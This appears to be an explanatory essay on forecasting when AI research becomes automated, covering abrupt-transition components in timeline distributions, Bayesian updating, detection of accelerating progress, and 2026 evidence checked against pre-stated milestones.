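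Ord objects to summing up such a forecast as "four years", because most listeners would take that to mean three to five. They would also treat the named year as a deadline and dismiss the forecaster once it passed. He thinks it is just as wrong for a government to pick whichever credible date it prefers. A mayor told that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't erupt just because experts find that outcome credible too.

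He recommends hedging, which means giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge more. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be betting on early dates instead of hedging, and so neglecting projects that take years to produce results. A book, for example, needs about five years to have an effect. He estimates a 1 in 5 chance that it would come too late, so it would keep 80% of its expected value.

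The same calculation shows that a small abrupt component matters much more for an emergency plan for the coming year than for a five-year project. In the running example, the component lowers the project's chance of finishing before the milestone from 83% to 81%, which almost nobody should treat as a reason to cancel a project such as a book. The chance that someone will need the emergency plan becomes fifteen times as high.

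One commenter agreed that distributions should be wide but replied that most people should still concentrate on short timelines. The commenter put the chance of full automation of AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. On this view, work aimed at early arrival also achieves more, because fewer people are doing it, today's conditions are easier to plan for, and short timelines are more dangerous. It would also remain useful if AI came later, whereas work aimed at late arrival would be less useful if AI came early. Another commenter doubted that people were hedging well, because researchers working on problems other than alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) seldom consider how to solve them if AI came soon.

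Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, distinguishes a scenario's probability from its "leverage", the good that a given effort would do if it happened. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research became fully automated by 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a faster transition makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. At 50%, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought finds this plausible for experienced researchers who can start now, but not for funders, who need time to spend large sums well. Overall, it thinks efforts to prevent a takeover have the most leverage in timelines of 2 to 10 years, while efforts to improve the future in other ways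 have the most in timelines of more than 10 years.

A forecaster has to multiply such estimates by the probabilities to use them, and the extra term does matter here. Suppose one plan helps only if the milestone arrives within two years, and another only if it arrives between years two and ten. Under the central component alone, the probabilities are 1.2% and 48.8%, so the early plan needs about 40 times the leverage of the later one to be worth as much. With the abrupt component, the probabilities are 2.8% and 49.0%, and the early plan needs about 17 times the leverage.

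That change is large enough to justify some emergency planning, particularly where nobody has done any and the first steps take few resources. It doesn't justify putting most effort into preparing for early arrival, unless that work has many times more leverage. The commenter's conclusion rests on a central forecast that gives early dates a high probability, so it would stand without any abrupt component. Someone who expects smooth progress to take ten years can't reach the same conclusion by adding a 5% chance of a jump.

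### Reporting the extra term

A median and an interval don't let a reader recover the abrupt component, so the forecaster has to state it separately. For the running example, a sufficient report would contain the following:

| Item | Running example |
|---|---|
| Weight and event | 5% that an abrupt transition brings the milestone |
| Timing of the abrupt component | Exponential, mean of 5 years |
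| Probability within 1, 2, 3 and 5 years | 1.0%, 2.8%, 6.6%, 18.9% |
| The same without the abrupt component | 0.06%, 1.2%, 4.6%, 16.6% |
| Median and 80% interval | 9.7 years; 3.6 to 24.5 years |

The early probabilities are the most important addition. They also make it easy for readers to substitute their own weight, which is useful when informed people disagree about p by factors of ten or more. At a fixed date, the mixture is a straight line in p. The first-year probability is 0.06% plus 0.18 percentage points for each percentage point of weight, so someone who prefers a weight of 2% gets 0.42%. Quantiles have no equally simple rule. (In a race model, the forecaster would report the jump's yearly hazard in place of the weight.)

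Publishing more quantiles is a less effective solution. In the discussion of *Broad Timelines*, one commenter suggested giving the public the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, and perhaps the 5% and 95% quantiles too. This describes the width of a forecast better than a single year does. But the abrupt component moves the 5% quantile only from 3.1 years to 2.6, which few readers would notice. The effect becomes obvious only at the 1% quantile, which hardly anyone publishes and which falls from 1.9 years to 1.0.

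A forecast of a level, such as output, should include the median, the mean, and the share of the mean that comes from the unlikely scenario. For example, "Output will probably be about 1.5 times today's, but a 5% chance of 30% growth raises the average to 11 times" shows why the median and the mean, both honest summaries of the same forecast, differ sevenfold.

For audiences without statistical training, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. But "can't rule out" could mean anything from 0.1% to 20%, and the probability added by the extra term falls within that range. A version with numbers is hardly longer: "There is about a 1 in 100 chance that it happens within a year, and a slightly better than even chance within ten."

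## Revising the forecast as time passes

If a year passes without the milestone, the abrupt component in the running example should lose some of its weight, because it gave that year a higher probability of arrival than the central component did. Let S_abrupt(t) and S_central(t) be the probabilities of no arrival by time t under the two components. Bayes' rule then gives the new weight:

p_new = p · S_abrupt(t) / [p · S_abrupt(t) + (1 − p) · S_central(t)]

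After five years, S_abrupt is e^(−1), or 0.368, and S_central is 0.834, so

p_new = 0.05 × 0.368 / (0.05 × 0.368 + 0.95 × 0.834) = 0.0184 / 0.8107 = 2.3%

The same calculation is shorter in odds. The forecaster starts at 1 to 19 and multiplies those odds by 0.368/0.834, or 0.44. This multiplier is a Bayes factor, the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another.

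| Years without arrival | Weight | Chance that a jump brings the milestone in the following year | Chance of arrival by either route in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 0.91% | 0.97% |
| 1 | 4.1% | 0.75% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 0.63% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 2.3% | 0.41% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 0.25% | 10.7% |

At the start, a jump accounts for 94% of the probability of reaching the milestone within the next year. After five years without reaching it, that share falls to 5%, mainly because smooth progress might by then reach the milestone at any time. The median date also moves from 9.7 to 11.5 years after the original forecast, even if both components of the forecast were right.

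A forecaster can anticipate these changes but has no reason to lower the weight in advance, because its expected value after the first year is still 5%. There is a 99% chance that the milestone does not arrive that year and the weight falls to 4.1%, and a 1% chance that it does arrive, in which case a jump was probably responsible.

How quickly the abrupt component's weight falls depends on when that component predicts a jump. If the transition needs three breakthroughs in a row, five years without the milestone lower the weight to 2.6%. If the hazard rises with capability, they lower it only to 4.3%, because a jump was unlikely so early. The formula uses only the fact that the milestone hasn't arrived. Five years of new trend data would be a reason to refit the central component as well.

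In a race model, by contrast, if the hazard of a jump is known to be 1% a year, the chance in year six is still 1% after five quiet years. The yearly chance falls only if the forecaster is uncertain about the hazard. Suppose that uncertainty follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1% a year. After n quiet years, the average hazard is 1/(100 + n), which has the same form as Davidson's semi-informative priors. It falls to 0.95% after five years. A forecaster who gets the same initial 1% from the running example's 5% chance of a 20% hazard would lower it to about 0.4% after the same five years.

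### Reading an apparent acceleration

Few years pass without any progress, and faster progress is harder to interpret than none. A speedup may be measurement noise, a lasting shift to a faster but steady rate, or the start of an abrupt transition.

Suppose a measure of AI progress has doubled every four months for years, and a measurement over the latest three months gives a doubling time of two. From experience, 80% of such measurements fall within a factor of 1.6 of the true value, so their logarithms have a standard deviation of ln 1.6 / 1.28, or 0.367. Compared with a true doubling time of two months, a true value of four makes this measurement less likely by a factor of

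exp(−½ · (ln 2 / 0.367)²) = 0.168

The Bayes factor against noise is therefore about 6, both for a new steady doubling time of two months and for an explosion whose doubling time has just reached two months, so this measurement can't distinguish between them. The next measurement might, because if each doubling in an explosion takes 76% as long as the last (the ratio in Chan and colleagues' calculation), the doubling time would average about 1.3 months over the following three months, rather than two.

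| Explanation | Before | After measuring 2 months | After measuring 2 months again | If the second measurement is 1.3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 90% | 60% | 21% | 2% |
| New steady rate | 9% | 36% | 75% | 80% |
| Explosion | 1% | 4% | 4% | 18% |

Two measurements are enough to make noise an unlikely explanation. But even if the second is exactly what an explosion would produce, a new steady rate with some measurement error is still more likely. If the milestone is ten doublings away, reaching it would take 40 months at the old rate, 20 at the new steady rate and about 6 in an explosion.

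The Bayes factor of 6 also assumes that the forecaster had specified beforehand that the new doubling time would be two months. A forecaster who had expected some change, but whose 80% interval for the new doubling time was 1.3 to 12 months, gets a factor of 1.8. A forecaster also cannot multiply the factors from two benchmarks as if they were independent, because the same new model may raise scores on both.

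When revising a forecast, it helps to consider how much work each improvement took as well as when it arrived. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls a gain recursive if an AI system helps to build its successor, and the successor then needs less work for an improvement of the same size or achieves a bigger one with the same resources. It reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for gains that continue along a sequence of systems. Improvements can arrive faster even while each one takes more work, for example because more people and machines work in parallel. Progress should then keep accelerating only as long as those extra inputs keep growing.

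An acceleration caused by AI can also be temporary. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this a growth spurt. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if the cost of that process falls to zero, overall efficiency no more than doubles. During the spurt, a forecaster would see progress speed up and have good evidence that AI was responsible.

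### How soon an ideal observer could tell

Li and colleagues calculated how quickly anyone could recognise an explosion under very favourable conditions. Their observer sees exactly when each improvement arrives, and knows the initial rate of improvements and how much each one would raise that rate if progress were accelerating. After a fixed number of improvements, the observer decides once whether progress is steady or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case.

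Let ℓ be the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each improvement. After k improvements, the accelerating process differs from the steady one by kℓ on the logarithmic scale. The next waiting time then adds about (kℓ)²/2 to the expected logarithm of the Bayes factor. Over n improvements these contributions add up to about

ℓ²n³ / 6

A reliable decision needs a fixed amount of evidence, so n³ must be proportional to 1/ℓ², where n is the number of improvements and ℓ is the strength of the acceleration. This makes n proportional to ℓ^(−2/3), so an acceleration one eighth as strong takes four times as many improvements to detect. For a 5% error, n is close to 3.19 · ℓ^(−2/3) when ℓ is small.

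If each improvement raises software quality by 1%, ℓ is about 0.0039 at the feedback strength Chan and colleagues use. The observer then needs 130 improvements, and by the last one the arrival rate has risen by about two thirds. The table also covers larger improvements.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to the decision | Time left before the explosion (5–95% range) |
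|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 9.4–10.8 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 4.4–6.9 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 0.9–2.8 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.1–0.6 months |

The time left to respond is most of a year if the improvements are many and small, but only weeks or days if they are few and large. Li and colleagues calculate that, when each improvement is a doubling, a response that takes twelve months must start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. Their example begins with an expected doubling time of 4.5 months, so that response would have to start before there was any acceleration to detect.

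A real observer would usually do worse. Li and colleagues suggest, without proof, that an observer who doesn't know the initial rate needs about 1.59 times as many improvements. For improvements of 1%, that would delay the decision to about nine months and leave seven or eight months. If the observer doesn't know the strength of the acceleration either, no fixed number of improvements is enough, because a sufficiently weak acceleration looks the same as none. The observer therefore has to choose the weakest acceleration worth detecting.

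Someone watching AI progress also doesn't know when an acceleration would begin, and will probably check the data repeatedly, which raises the chance of a false alarm above 5%. The test also allows for only two possibilities, so a single lasting jump in the rate, which is neither, could be mistaken for an acceleration.

Outsiders can't count the improvements reliably. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model and grouped them into 372 families of related results. A day later it withdrew three because of a sign error. The number of new ideas could be 719, 372 or much smaller, depending on what counts as one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a real observer may have useful information that their model leaves out. A company that records how much work each improvement took might recognise an explosion sooner than it could from the arrival times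 alone.

### Measurements from 2026

AI companies report that AI speeds up their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but adds that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. In its July assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers and did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI.

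Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

(return to research) × (response of research to AI capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1

They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The first quantity is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both grew roughly threefold a year, which gives 1. They set the third at 6.5, based on the relationship between computing power and index scores. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra index point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7,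 so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

They estimate that the actual figure is about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported in the spring that AI made them about four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since February 2025, when studies showed no clear benefit, and 9% per point compounds to about a fourfold gain over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would give 4.4% per point.

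The conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on uncertain inputs. The threefold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study, but the paper also lists a 2026 estimate of tenfold. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and the growth of research effort is unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% return per point. Research effort has probably also grown faster, which would raise the threshold again. The 9% is also an average over 16 points. If the last doubling in productivity came within the final four points, the recent return would be 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

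Two of them are more direct in a research note that METR (2026) published in July. They call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They do not find overwhelming support for any of the proposed bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* puts more weight on such friction. It predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight, because adding more agents and computing power also adds waste and repetition. This is an opinion not backed by measurement, but if it is right, a fast year would turn out to be a spurt.

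METR later estimated, in November, that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, which resembles the halved doubling time in the worked example. If METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 is roughly an 80% interval, the Bayes factor for a twofold acceleration over none is about 10, which is fairly strong evidence that the acceleration isn't just noise, at least at one company.

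It is much weaker evidence for an explosion, because a loop that can't sustain itself can still double the pace of progress. With a return of 9% per point, the product of Cunningham and colleagues' three quantities is about 0.56. If outside research inputs grew steadily, the pace of algorithmic progress would then settle at 1/(1 − 0.56), or 2.3, times what it would be without the loop. Repeating METR's measurement a year later would help to distinguish the two cases, because the pace would have changed little if it had settled but would have risen sharply again in an explosion.

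### Stating in advance what would count against a forecast

Forecasters can avoid choosing a convenient interpretation afterwards by writing down their tests in advance. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's model asked whether anyone could test it before an automated coder arrived or 2031 ended, and requested smaller milestones with dates and named forecasters. In autumn 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did something similar for another group's prediction.

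Anthropic said in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood first made this testable by specifying that such an AI should be able to automate AI research, remote scientific work at most companies in the relevant fields, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. Under this test, the prediction has failed if AI systems clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027.

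Anthropic gave no probability for its forecast. Redwood assumed Anthropic's was about 50% and put its own at about 6%. The final outcome alone would give limited help in choosing between these estimates. A miss has a probability of 94% on Redwood's estimate and 50% on the one assumed for Anthropic, so it would favour Redwood's by a Bayes factor of only 1.9. A success would favour Anthropic's by about 8 to 1, but would come too late to be useful for planning.

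Redwood worked backwards from March 2027 to earlier milestones by compressing the timeline in *AI 2027* to about 60% of its original length.

| Date | What progress fast enough for Anthropic's prediction would look like |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast and usually completes day-long tasks |
| June 2026 | Engineers are almost 3 times as fast, and AI usually completes two-week tasks |
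| September 2026 | Engineers are about 5 times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI can do virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI can do virtually all AI research |

Redwood expected December 2026 to look like the March 2026 row. It also said beforehand that if something like the June marker came true, it would raise its probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%, a Bayes factor of 2.8. For this update to be consistent, the average over both outcomes, weighted by their likelihood, must stay at 6%. If the marker had a 10% chance of coming true, for example, Redwood would have to lower its probability to 5% if the marker did not come true.

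The markers were hard to judge even when their dates came. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in the spring would put the company ahead of the June marker, while the gains in METR's survey, 1.4 to 2 times, are closer to the March one. Redwood had warned that it might be difficult to establish how much AI sped up engineers. Task length is easier to judge. Redwood expected METR's trend to reach 16 hours by the end of 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 in February. By October, however, OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 35% of research tasks that take a person four to eight hours, so they were far from succeeding at most tasks that take many months. These were research tasks at a different company, but that probably doesn't explain such a wide gap.

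Progress in 2026 therefore seems to have been faster than Redwood expected and slower than Anthropic's prediction required. Redwood had planned to shorten its own timelines in this case, and it thought Anthropic should probably lengthen its own.

The missed markers count against Anthropic's prediction because Redwood assumed that the company expected fairly smooth progress. They are much weaker evidence against a sudden breakthrough, which could follow an ordinary September as easily as a fast one. Redwood thought that powerful AI by early 2027 would probably require such a breakthrough, which means much of its 6% was in effect the probability of an abrupt transition. That part of a forecast has no intermediate markers to miss, so it falls mainly as time passes. In the running example, it falls by less than one percentage point in the first quiet year.
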